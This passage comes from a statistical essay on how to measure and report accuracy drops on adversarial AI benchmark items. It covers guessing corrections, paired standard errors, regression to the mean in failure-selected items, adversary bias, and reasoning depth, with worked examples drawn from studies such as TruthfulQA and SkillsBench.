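They subtract in the opposite order, so a drop is negative in their version. By Cohen's *h*, GPT-5 lost more than GPT-4o (1.00 against 0.70). The drop in points also shows GPT-5 losing more, but the relative drop shows GPT-4o losing more.

The log-odds scale suits a trap that divides every model's odds by the same factor. There is some evidence for a similar pattern in image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plots the accuracy of many image classifiers on one test set against their accuracy on another, and the points lie closer to a straight line on a log-odds scale than on an ordinary one. On two pairs of test sets, though, R² rose only from 0.98 to 1.0, where 1.0 is a perfect fit. A straight line fits worst on the ordinary scale when the models' accuracies span a wide range.

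*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes a method that fits such a line to a group of baseline models, uses it to predict a model's accuracy on the second test set from its accuracy on the first, and credits the model with any accuracy above the prediction. This handles differences in standard accuracy better than any single formula, because the data determine how large a drop to expect. But the method needs many models, and Shah and Ozgur have only four with usable scores. Another limitation is that the evidence for straight lines comes from natural changes in the data, and a trap designed to mislead may not follow the same pattern.

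None of these scales is uniquely correct. In this study, GPT-5 lost twice as many correct answers as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o lost a larger share of its correct answers. Neither result establishes which model is more easily misled. GPT-5's drop is larger in points mostly because it started with more than twice as many correct answers.

### Correcting for guessing

The questions in Synthetic Web have short open answers, so a random guess is almost never right. On a multiple-choice test with M options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 1 ÷ M. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ M, and solving for *k* gives

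corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1 ÷ M) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ M)

*None of the Others* (2025) applies this formula to original and altered multiple-choice questions and calls it Cohen's kappa. With four options, an accuracy of 90% becomes 86.7% and 70% becomes 60%, so a 20-point drop becomes 26.7 points. When both sets have the same number of options, M, the correction multiplies the drop by M ÷ (M − 1). It multiplies the margin of error by the same factor, so the corrected drop is no more certain.

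Correcting for guessing matters more when the two sets have different numbers of options. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions with four options and 76% on adversarial versions with ten. Both scores become 73.3% after the correction, so fewer lucky guesses could explain the whole 4-point drop.

The chance level has to be right, and benchmark descriptions can be misleading about it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and ran a well-known leaderboard, rescaled each benchmark's scores so that random guessing counted as zero (*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*). For the MMLU-Pro test, it assumed that every question had ten options. A user, ekurtic, checked the data and found that only 83% of the questions have ten, while the rest have between three and nine (*Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*). *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand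 audiovisual art, avoids this problem by correcting each question for its own number of options and then averaging.

Adversarial items can also violate the correction's assumption that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, because a model that falls for a trap favors one particular wrong option. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) showed that misinformed test-takers can expect lower scores than completely ignorant ones. A model that gets 10% on four-option trap questions has a corrected accuracy of −20%. The negative value is useful evidence that something is steering the model toward wrong options, though it can't be the share of answers the model knows.

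### Floors and ceilings

The drop in points can never exceed the standard accuracy. GPT-4o could have lost at most 27.2 points, however strongly the false article affected its answers, and o4-mini could have lost at most 0.3. o4-mini's accuracy fell from 0.3% to 0.0%, or from about 20 correct answers out of 5,870 to none. This drop is statistically significant in Shah and Ozgur's test (p < 0.00001), but it is no use as a measure of vulnerability. o4-mini is the second most robust of the six models if the drop is measured in points (0.3), but the most vulnerable if it is measured as a percentage of standard accuracy (100%). It can't be ranked by the change in odds, because its final odds are zero.

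This is a floor effect. If a model gets a question wrong even in its standard form, it is impossible to tell whether the trap would have worked, because the answer is wrong either way. The two weakest models failed nearly all the questions in both conditions, so for them the study tested searching and combining information, and the false article could hardly lower their scores. Even GPT-5 failed about a third of the standard attempts. Zheng and colleagues were therefore right to grade their item-writers only by the drop among strong models. *PromptRobust* (2023), which introduced the relative drop as the "performance drop rate", also excludes language models that did poorly on unaltered prompts. Dividing the drop by a small standard accuracy would have hidden the floor effect without removing it.

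On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the chance level, which is 25% for four-option questions. If a model scores 27% on these questions without traps, adding traps can lower its accuracy by only two points unless they push it below chance.

Strong models have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. If two models score 99.0% and 99.8% on the standard items, their accuracies look nearly the same, although the first makes five times as many errors. If both then fall to 90% on the adversarial items, their drops are similar in percentage points (9.0 and 9.8) but clearly different in log-odds (2.40 and 4.02). Log-odds show such differences reliably only if the accuracies are precise enough. With 200 items, 99% means two wrong answers and 99.5% means one, so a single chance error or a mistake in the answer key could account for the gap.

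Log-odds can be very sensitive to small changes in accuracy near 100%. Human accuracy fell by 5 points, from 98% to 93%, but the difference in log-odds is 1.31, more than half of GPT-5's. One more wrong answer among 50 in the standard condition would have lowered the human score there to 96% and the difference in log-odds to 0.59.

Adversarial scores near the maximum also hide differences, which is why Humanity's First Exam needed its stricter scoring rule. A drop is best measured when standard accuracy is high but not perfect and adversarial accuracy is well away from both 0% and 100%.

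### How precise a drop is

The measured drop would differ on another set of items made in the same way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and adapts standard statistics to estimate this variation. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop.

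When the standard and adversarial items are unrelated, the standard error of the drop is

SE (unpaired) = √( S(1 − S) ÷ n₁ + A(1 − A) ÷ n₂ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of standard and adversarial items. Take a model that gets 90% of 200 standard items and 75% of 200 adversarial ones. The standard error is √(0.00045 + 0.00094) = 0.037, or 3.7 points, and the 95% interval is 15 ± 7.3 points. The true drop could plausibly be anything from 8 to 22.

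With matched pairs, a better calculation is available. It uses only the pairs where the model's two results differ:

SE (paired) = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n )

Here *b* is the share of pairs where the standard item is right and the adversarial one wrong, *c* is the share where the reverse happens, and *n* is the number of pairs. The drop itself is *b* − *c*. Suppose the 200 items of each kind above were matched, and the results were as follows:

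| | Adversarial item right | Adversarial item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard item right | 146 pairs (73%) | 34 pairs (17%) |
| Standard item wrong | 4 pairs (2%) | 16 pairs (8%) |

The accuracies are still 90% and 75%, and the drop is still 17% − 2% = 15 points. But the standard error is now √((0.19 − 0.0225) ÷ 200) = 0.029, and the interval narrows to ± 5.7 points. A tester would need about 330 unrelated items of each kind to get the same precision.

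Pairing helps because some problems are hard in either form, and comparing each problem with its own altered version removes that variation. The gain depends on how strongly the result on one version predicts the result on the other. If the two results were independent, 22.5% of pairs would go from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right, and the paired formula would give the same ± 7.3 as the unpaired one.

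Miller's examples compare two models on the same questions, but the same arithmetic applies to one model on two versions of each question. Pairing also makes smaller drops detectable. According to Miller's formula for planning an evaluation, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85% requires about 680 items of each kind if the items are unrelated. About 275 pairs are enough if the model's answer changes from right to wrong in 7% of pairs and from wrong to right in 2%.

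The flips are also worth reporting because a small drop can hide a lot of instability. Ackerman and colleagues made harmless changes to questions, such as typos, capital letters and paraphrases, and found that models' answers often changed, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. One model, Llama2-chat, wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but got it right when the same question was in capitals. Changes like these largely cancel out in the average. Some of the flips from right to wrong in any paired test would therefore probably have happened without a trap.

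These formulas are unreliable for small sets of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did so less often. If a model gets all 20 of 20 items right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is exactly 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an alternative that Shah and Ozgur also use, runs from 84% to 100%.

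Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for estimating an interval for the drop. A program draws many pairs of plausible values for the two accuracies given the results, subtracts one value from the other in each pair, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. The same draws give an interval for the odds ratio, whose logarithm is the difference in log-odds. The method also has a version for paired results.

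### Related items and repeated attempts

All the formulas so far treat each item or pair as independent evidence. This assumption is wrong for many adversarial benchmarks, because they include several variations of each problem. If a model gets the original problem wrong, it will probably get most of the variations wrong too, so ten variations of one problem provide much less information than ten different problems.

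Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the spread of a small mathematics model's scores on GSM-Symbolic, the set of rewritten school problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random draws. With ten variations of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary formula's 95% intervals stayed about the same width, and with ten templates they contained the right value only 51% of the time.

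A rough correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

where V is the number of variations per source and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly results from the same source agree. Suppose the 200 pairs above came from 50 original problems with four variations each, and ρ were 0.5. The factor would be √2.5 = 1.58, and the interval would widen from ± 5.7 to ± 9.0. For a paired drop, ρ should describe the agreement between the *differences* within each source. This may be lower than the agreement between accuracies, since a trap can work equally well on easy and hard problems. Qiu's figures are for accuracy alone, so they don't reveal how much the uncertainty of a drop would grow.

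Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the agreement from the results themselves. On real benchmarks, they were up to three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But this method needs a fair number of sources. Qiu used a similar method, resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals contained the right value only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from earlier results on other problems worked better.

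Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation: a model may give different answers to the same question, and the benchmark could have contained different questions. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces only the variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

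The gains can still be large. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Miller warns against seeking the same benefit by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, because this changes the behavior under test and can increase the variation between questions, which averaging can't remove.

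Counting every attempt as a new item is a mistake because it makes results look more precise than they are. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, includes clustered standard errors to avoid this. Shah and Ozgur make the mistake in their main table, where the interval for GPT-5's standard accuracy, 63.8% to 66.3%, treats all 5,870 attempts as independent, although they cover only 587 questions. If GPT-5 always got the same result on all ten attempts at a question, the correct margin would be about ± 3.9 points instead of ± 1.2.

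They also give a wider interval, 65.3 ± 3.0, after grouping the attempts by invented world and attempt number. This is better, but each set of questions appears in ten of the 40 groups, so the interval may still be too narrow. Its width matters little for a drop of 47 points, but could determine whether a drop of 3 points can be distinguished from chance.

Using another model as the grader can add further uncertainty. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, because they ignored how results changed with the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. The risk is probably lower in Synthetic Web, where Claude Opus 4.1 mostly matched short answers against a key. It would be higher for essays, and higher still if the adversarial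 answers were harder to grade than the standard ones.

### What to report

A report of an accuracy drop should give both accuracies, because a reader can calculate every version of the drop from them but can't recover them from the drop alone. It should also state the number of items of each kind, the number of separate sources they came from, the attempts per item, the chance level and a 95% interval. If the items are paired, it should include the flips in each direction. The example above needs only a few lines:

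The model answered 180 of 200 standard items correctly (90%) and 150 of their 200 altered versions (75%), a drop of 15 points (paired 95% interval 9.3 to 20.7). It answered only the standard item correctly in 34 pairs and only the altered version in 4. Each pair came from a different source problem. The model had one attempt per item, and every item had four options, so guessing would average 25%.

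A reader can calculate from this that the relative drop is 17%, the odds of a correct answer fell from 9:1 to 3:1, and the drop corrected for guessing is 20 points.

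## What happens when items are chosen because a model failed them

The formulas above assume that nobody looked at the model's answers when choosing the items, but makers of adversarial items often do. If they keep the items a model got wrong and score the model on those same answers, the drop will be too large, because some of the errors were bad luck. This is *regression to the mean*, in which items picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one on a second run.

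### A drop that comes from chance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 items, and chance alone determines which ones it misses. It tries each item once and gets about 100 wrong, and the test maker labels those items adversarial. The model's accuracy on them is 0%, so it appears to drop by 90 points. But the model still has a 90% chance of solving each of them, so on a second attempt it would get about 90 right, which means its accuracy hasn't really dropped.

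Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 items 98% of the time and the other 100 only 20% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 90.2%. On one attempt, it fails about 18 of the easy items and 80 of the hard ones, or 98 in total. On a second attempt at those 98, it solves nearly all of the 18 easy items and about 16 of the 80 hard ones, for an accuracy of 34%. The real drop is therefore 56 points. The model's first-attempt score on these items overstates the drop by 34 points, because it is 0% by construction.

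Both results follow from one formula. An item that the model solves with probability *p* has a probability of 1 − *p* of entering the adversarial set, so the expected accuracy on a second attempt is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of 1 − *p*. This simplifies to

accuracy on a second attempt = μ − σ² ÷ (1 − μ)

where μ is the average of *p* over all the items and σ² is its variance, a measure of how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. The real drop is σ² ÷ (1 − μ). In the first example σ² is zero, so there is no drop. In the second it is 0.0548, and 0.0548 ÷ 0.098 = 0.56. If the model always solved some items and never solved the others, the real drop would be the full 90 points. A single attempt per item can't distinguish these cases, because the model fails about 10% of the items in all of them.

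The items that the model got right are also a biased sample. In the second example, the model scores 100% on these 902 items at selection but 96% on a second attempt. They are not standard items, because the maker sorted them by the model's results. The right comparison for the items the model failed is the whole pool or a random sample of it.

Testers can make a similar mistake with matched pairs by keeping only those whose standard item the model solved. They may do this because when a model fails the standard item, its result on the adversarial one is little evidence of the trap's effect. Suppose the model solves each version 90% of the time and the trap has no effect. Keeping only those pairs raises its standard accuracy to 100% and leaves its adversarial accuracy at 90%, a false drop of 10 points. Testers can avoid this by using one attempt to choose the pairs and another to score them.

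### Stricter and looser selection rules

The size of the error depends on how many failures the maker requires. The table applies four selection rules to the pool of 900 easy and 100 hard items. "Fresh" attempts are those not used to select items.

| Items kept | Number kept | Accuracy on the selection attempts | Accuracy on fresh attempts | Real drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on a single attempt | 98 | 0% | 34% | 56 points |
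| Failed all of three attempts | 51 | 0% | 20% | 70 points |
| Failed at least one of three | 152 | 36% | 47% | 43 points |
| Failed at least one of 20 | 399 | 75% | 78% | 12 points |

Requiring three failures in a row removes nearly all the easy items, since the model's chance of failing an easy item three times is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. It also discards about half of the hard items, because the model sometimes solves them. The loosest rule keeps all the hard items but adds about 299 easy ones, so three quarters of its "adversarial" items are easy. This is a larger problem than regression to the mean, which makes the selection accuracy only 3 points too low.

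Humanity's First Exam used a rule of this loose kind, keeping a starting question if a panel of models made at least one error in 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that an item is kept is 1 − *p*²⁰. This is 64% for an item that the models solve 95% of the time and 18% for one that they solve 99% of the time. The rule would therefore keep about 180 of 1,000 items of the second kind, although the models would solve 99% of those on the next attempt.

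*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an unrelated benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a much stricter rule. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went on to human review only if the models couldn't solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for review.

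On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute the correct answers to noise, since models sometimes guess right, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. Scores this low also mean that these models could usually solve few of the questions. The selected questions were therefore consistently hard for them, but the selection rule didn't separate questions that exploit a failure mode from those that require knowledge the models lacked.

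### How much of a loss survives new trials

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalyzes coding-agent results and gives an idea of how large the effect can be in real data. The results come from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks that agents attempt with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions and scripts. Its leaderboard includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Skills help on average, but in some cases agents did worse with them, and other researchers had begun to use such losses to decide which skills to remove. Zhang and Long examined whether the losses were real. Each agent attempts the same task under two conditions, so the comparison has the same structure as a matched pair.

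Zhang and Long had 1,421 cases, each with one agent setup on one task and at most three trials per condition. A loss appeared in 169 cases. Their main test used the 1,202 cases with at least two trials per condition. They set aside one random trial from each condition, picked the cases that showed a loss on the remaining trials, and checked those cases on the trials set aside. They averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

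The cases chosen because they showed a loss averaged −56.2 points on the trials used to choose them and −9.9 points on the held-out trials. The 95% interval for the held-out average is −16.8 to −2.7, so part of the loss was probably real. The ratio of the two averages, 18%, does not give the share of losses that were real, because the cases differ from one another and a problem that affected several trials in one condition, such as a server fault, could also have affected the held-out trials.

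Zhang and Long also picked cases in which the agent scored at least 80% without skills. With skills, the score in these cases changed by an average of −16.1 points on the trials used to pick them, but by only −0.5 points on held-out trials, with an interval from −4.0 to +3.1. Almost all of the apparent loss came from picking cases in which the agent had been lucky without skills. Keeping only the pairs whose standard item the model solved makes the same mistake.

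To find out how many losses chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" among the trials of each case. If skills had no effect, about 328 cases would show a loss, nearly twice the 169 that did. The observed losses are therefore no evidence that skills do harm, although some skills may. When the researchers pooled the results by task and corrected for the number of tests, no task had a statistically significant loss. Of the thirteen tasks that had an overall loss and appeared in both data batches, eight showed a loss in one batch and a gain in the other.

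Such errors can lead to bad decisions. One simple policy gives an agent skills only on tasks where it scores below 80% without them. On the recorded trials, this appeared to gain 2.9 points over always providing skills, but it appeared to gain 4.5 points when the labels were shuffled so that skills could have no effect. On held-out trials, the gain was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Luck alone can produce such an apparent gain. An agent with a 70% chance of success, with or without skills, passes three trials in a row 34% of the time. The policy then withholds the skills and records a score of 100% instead of the true 70%. Averaged over all outcomes, this adds about 10 points.

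*Beyond the Mean* (2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary benchmark questions. It compares versions of the open models Llama and Qwen on the same items. Accuracy mostly rose on items where it had been low and fell on items where it had been high. Regression to the mean can't explain all of the changes, because they also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. But a new version can be expected to do somewhat better on items that its predecessor failed, even if it is no better overall.

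Choosing the best of many models has the same effect as choosing the worst of many items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the published score of 79.2% shared by the top two of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates of luck's contribution to the top score range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. A researcher who highlights the largest drop among many models, subjects and item writers should likewise expect a smaller drop on new items.

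### Harm to the adversary model and its relatives

The adversary model's score at selection is too low because of regression to the mean, and fresh attempts correct this. Its corrected score still isn't comparable with other models' scores, because the items were chosen for its weaknesses and may be harder for it than for an equally capable model with different weaknesses.

The most thorough test of this is a 2021 experiment by Phang, Chen and colleagues, described in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary for AFLite, a filter that removes easily predicted items. They filtered four data sets: MNLI and SNLI, which test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered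 set. They trained the copies they tested separately from the copies they used for filtering, so the low scores can't simply be one copy's chance errors counted again.

Stronger adversaries generally produced items that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The remaining items were therefore hard for models in general, including many that had no part in choosing them. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance.

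A few of the weakest models did slightly better on three of the data sets as the adversary got stronger. One explanation from Phang and colleagues is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak adversary leaves in the items on which those shortcuts fail, while a stronger one predicts these items correctly and removes them.

The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, particularly on MNLI and SNLI. On these two sets, the strongest adversaries put nearly all the scores between 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread over 10 points are only about 0.6 points apart on average. On a set of 1,000 items, the standard error of a 40% score is 1.5 points, so chance could easily reorder neighboring models. Before filtering, the top six models were already within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI. Some of the reordering is therefore to be expected from small differences on hard items, and it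 need not mean that the filter favors particular models.

Rankings changed more consistently when the tested model and the adversary shared a pretrained base, the general-purpose model that developers then train for a specific task. In almost all these cases, the tested model fell in the ranking, usually by several places out of 18, and it never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. Random reshuffling would have moved some models up, so this is good evidence that the filter was unfair to models that shared the adversary's base. Stronger adversaries also left more items on which human labelers disagreed, so doubtful answer keys may account for part of the general difficulty.

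Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in items that people had written to fool a live model. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance and the largest DeBERTa models scored higher. RoBERTa-large, the adversary in those rounds, scored well below chance, which suggests that the writers had selected against its particular answers. There is less evidence here, because only two of the tested models had served as adversaries in the human-written data sets.

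All 18 models date from before 2022, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters. They were trained to pick a label for each item without writing out their reasoning, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in current models. Newer benchmarks may still be unfair to models related to the ones used to select their questions. For example, four of the five models used to select the Seal-0 questions came from OpenAI. If later OpenAI models share those four models' weaknesses, their Seal-0 scores will make them look worse than they are relative to other companies' models.

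### Questions written without testing them

The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) makes it possible to separate the effect of selection from the effect of writing questions to mislead. Its 817 questions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", each invite a common false belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans first wrote questions, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered correctly on every one of several attempts, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 "unfiltered" questions that they expected to cause false answers, and did not test these on GPT-3.

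Lin and colleagues give each model's average truthfulness score for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. Subtraction gives the average for the filtered questions, which for GPT-3 is (817 × 0.209 − 380 × 0.284) ÷ 437 = 0.144. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family, and for GPT-3 with a second prompt that encouraged truthful answers.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Gap |
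|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, with the prompt used for filtering | 14.4% | 28.4% | 14.0 points |
| GPT-3 175B, with the "helpful" prompt | 57.8% | 59.5% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 23.8% | 28.7% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 28.9% | 29.8% | 0.9 points |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 39.6% | 37.5% | −2.1 points |

The gap between unfiltered and filtered questions is 14.0 points for GPT-3. Across the ten models from the other three families, the gap averages 1.9 points and ranges from −2.1 to 6.2. Each gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the other models' gaps are compatible with zero, but GPT-3's is not. The filtered questions are therefore harder than the unfiltered ones mainly for GPT-3, the model whose failures were used to select them.

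The gap almost disappeared when the same model got the helpful prompt. With the four other prompts that Lin and colleagues tried, it was between 4.9 and 7.5 points. Much of what the filter found must have been errors that GPT-3 made with one particular prompt, which fits poorly with the idea of a repeatable failure mode. The unfiltered questions are better evidence of a repeatable weakness, because GPT-3 gave mostly false answers to those too, although nobody had selected them for its errors.

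Writing untested questions only partly solves the problem. Lin and colleagues had just learned what misled GPT-3, so its weaknesses probably influenced the unfiltered questions too. Those questions are also adversarial by design, so although they can serve as a fairer adversarial subset, they don't replace standard items, and the 14.0-point gap is not an accuracy drop in the usual sense.

### How to score selected items

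The simplest remedy is to select items with one set of attempts and score the model on a new set. If each item already has several attempts, the maker can select on some of them and score on the rest, as Zhang and Long did. They estimate that, for a benchmark the size of SkillsBench, three trials per condition can reliably detect a loss on a single task only if it is larger than about 24 points, and that ten trials would lower this threshold to about 13.

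A fresh attempt does not help if the model gives the same answer every time, as it may when its temperature is set to zero. Whether the model fails an item by chance then depends on the wording of the item and the prompt, so a fresh attempt should change that wording without changing the task. TruthfulQA shows how much the prompt can matter.

With matched pairs, a tester can also measure how large a drop the selection would produce by itself. The tester randomly swaps the labels "standard" and "adversarial" within each pair, applies the same selection rule, and recalculates the drop. Any average drop over many random swaps comes from the selection.

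The original adversary may not be available for a later check. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set out to write new questions comparable to TruthfulQA's, but could not repeat the filtering because OpenAI no longer offered the version of GPT-3 used for it. Two later GPT-3 models also did significantly better on the unfiltered questions, so they limited their work to the unfiltered questions. Test makers should therefore save the adversary's answers, its exact version and the prompt, and run the fresh attempts before publication.

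A second remedy is to test models that weren't used to select the items, since their scores need no correction for luck. In the example with 98 selected items, a second model whose weaknesses were unrelated to the adversary's would solve about 90% of them, while one with exactly the same weaknesses would solve 34%. A held-out model's score therefore measures how far the difficulty extends beyond the adversary. Given what happened to models that shared the adversary's base, at least some of the held-out models should come from other developers.

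Makers can also select items with several adversary models, but the number of items kept by chance depends on how they combine the results. Suppose three models each solve every item 90% of the time, with independent errors. Keeping items that at least one model fails would keep 27% of them by chance, while requiring all three to fail would keep only 0.1%. The stricter rule favors weaknesses that the models share, though it leaves fewer items and misses any weakness that only one model has. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse group of adversaries to reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but they didn't test this. Several versions of one model are a poor substitute for a diverse group. Adversarial NLI used different versions of RoBERTa in its later rounds, and RoBERTa-large still did worse than chance on the items from those rounds.

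Whatever the method, reports should list the adversary's result separately and exclude it from averages and rankings. Suppose model A, the adversary, solves 90% of a pool, fails 98 items at selection, and gets 34% of those right on fresh attempts. Model B, from another developer, also solves 90% of the pool and gets 70% of the 98 right. A's 0% at selection belongs in the description of how the items were made. A's real drop is 56 points and B's is 20, so the average of 38 matches neither. B's drop is the better estimate of how much harder the items are for models in general, and the other 36 points of A's drop are specific to A.

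## Targeting a failure mode compared with demanding more reasoning steps

Choosing items because models fail them favors long items as well as tricky ones, since every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. An adversarial subset can therefore produce a large accuracy drop just because its items require more steps. *Reasoning depth* is the number of steps that a correct solution needs, where each step uses the result of an earlier one. A test maker can add steps and traps to an item independently.

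### Four versions of one problem

The pencil problem can be short or long, with or without its irrelevant clause:

| | No trap | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| **Few steps** | Pencils cost 3 dollars each. Sam buys 4 pencils. How much does Sam pay? (Key: 12) | Pencils cost 3 dollars each. Sam buys 4 pencils, and 2 of them are a bit shorter than the rest. How much does Sam pay? (Key: 12. Trapped answer: 6) |
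| **Many steps** | Pencils cost 3 dollars each. Sam buys 4 pencils and pays with a 20-dollar bill. He gives half of the change to his brother and spends half of what is left on an eraser. How much does the eraser cost? (Key: 2) | The same problem, but 2 of the 4 pencils are a bit shorter than the rest. (Key: 2. Trapped answer: 3.50) |

The long versions need four steps: 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8, 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The clause about the short pencils adds no steps, because a correct solution ignores it.

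Two items in the same row differ only in the trap, and two in the same column differ only in depth. The top left and bottom right items differ in both. The same is true of a benchmark's adversarial and standard items whenever the adversarial ones need more steps. That could easily happen in BenchBench, where the item-writing models are told to write "harder" questions.

### How small errors add up

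If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, it gets a two-step item right 96% of the time (0.98²) and a twenty-step item right 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Accuracy drops 29 points even though neither item targets a failure mode.

By the same formula, accuracy falls to a chosen level *s* after ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*) steps. A model with 98% accuracy per step falls to 50% after about 34 steps. At 99% per step it takes 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes almost 700. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A drop caused only by depth may therefore mostly disappear in a slightly better model. However, the formula is an idealization, because the paper also reports that real models do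 not have a constant step accuracy and sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Models usually lose accuracy when problems require more steps. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), six strong models attempted logic problems with depths from 4 to 32, 30 at each depth, and all six did worse as the depth grew. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. Only Qwen3.5-397B still reached 40% at depth 28. In *BanglaMATH*, every model scored above 70% on school problems with one or two steps and below 50% on those with four or more, though these were different problems and may have differed in other ways.

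More steps do not always lower accuracy. On the logic problems in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o and o3-mini stayed at 99% or above through depth 10, except that GPT-4o did badly at depth 2, where it tended to answer without working through the problem. GPT-4o was near chance at 8 steps on the other test, so step counts are comparable only between items whose steps are similar. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse at depth 7 and recovered by depth 8. All 31 of its errors at depth 7 were on items whose correct answer was "true". Independent slips would not produce that pattern, so this looks more like a specific failure that happened to appear at one depth.

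Scoring rules can also make errors compound. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rewrite short Chinese logic problems into longer ones with an average of 4.7 sub-questions each. An item counts as correct only if the model answers every sub-question correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.8% on the original problems and 77.6% on the rewritten ones, but it answered 92.6% of the individual sub-questions correctly, so the drop comes from the all-or-nothing rule. GLM-5.3 fell from 87.3% to 67.2% even when each sub-question counted separately, so the new items were harder for it. The reason is unclear because the rewriting added branches, misleading premises and alternative names for the same people together.

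### Separating the two effects

Suppose a model has the following accuracies on the four kinds of item. The numbers are invented.

| | No trap | Trap | Effect of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few steps** | 98% | 70% | 28 points |
| **Many steps** | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| **Effect of depth** | 18 points | 25 points | |

A benchmark that compares short plain items with long trap items would show a 53-point drop in accuracy. The trap alone lowers accuracy by 28 points and the added depth alone lowers it by 18. The remaining 7 points appear only when an item has both. Attributing all 53 points to the trap would make its effect on short items look nearly twice as large as it is.

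The remaining 7 points belong to neither cause by itself. They could mean that a model is easier to mislead when it has more to keep track of. However, they depend on measuring the drop in points. The matching logistic model, which works in log-odds, is

log-odds of a correct answer = 3.89 − 3.04 × trap − 2.51 × depth + 1.46 × trap × depth

where "trap" is 1 for items with a trap and 0 for the others, and "depth" is 1 for long items and 0 for short ones. The last term is positive, so on this scale the trap does *less* damage to long items than to short ones. It divides the odds of a correct answer by 21 on short items, from 49:1 to 2.3:1, but only by 4.9 on long items. Without the last term, the model would predict an accuracy of 16% on long trap items instead of 45%.

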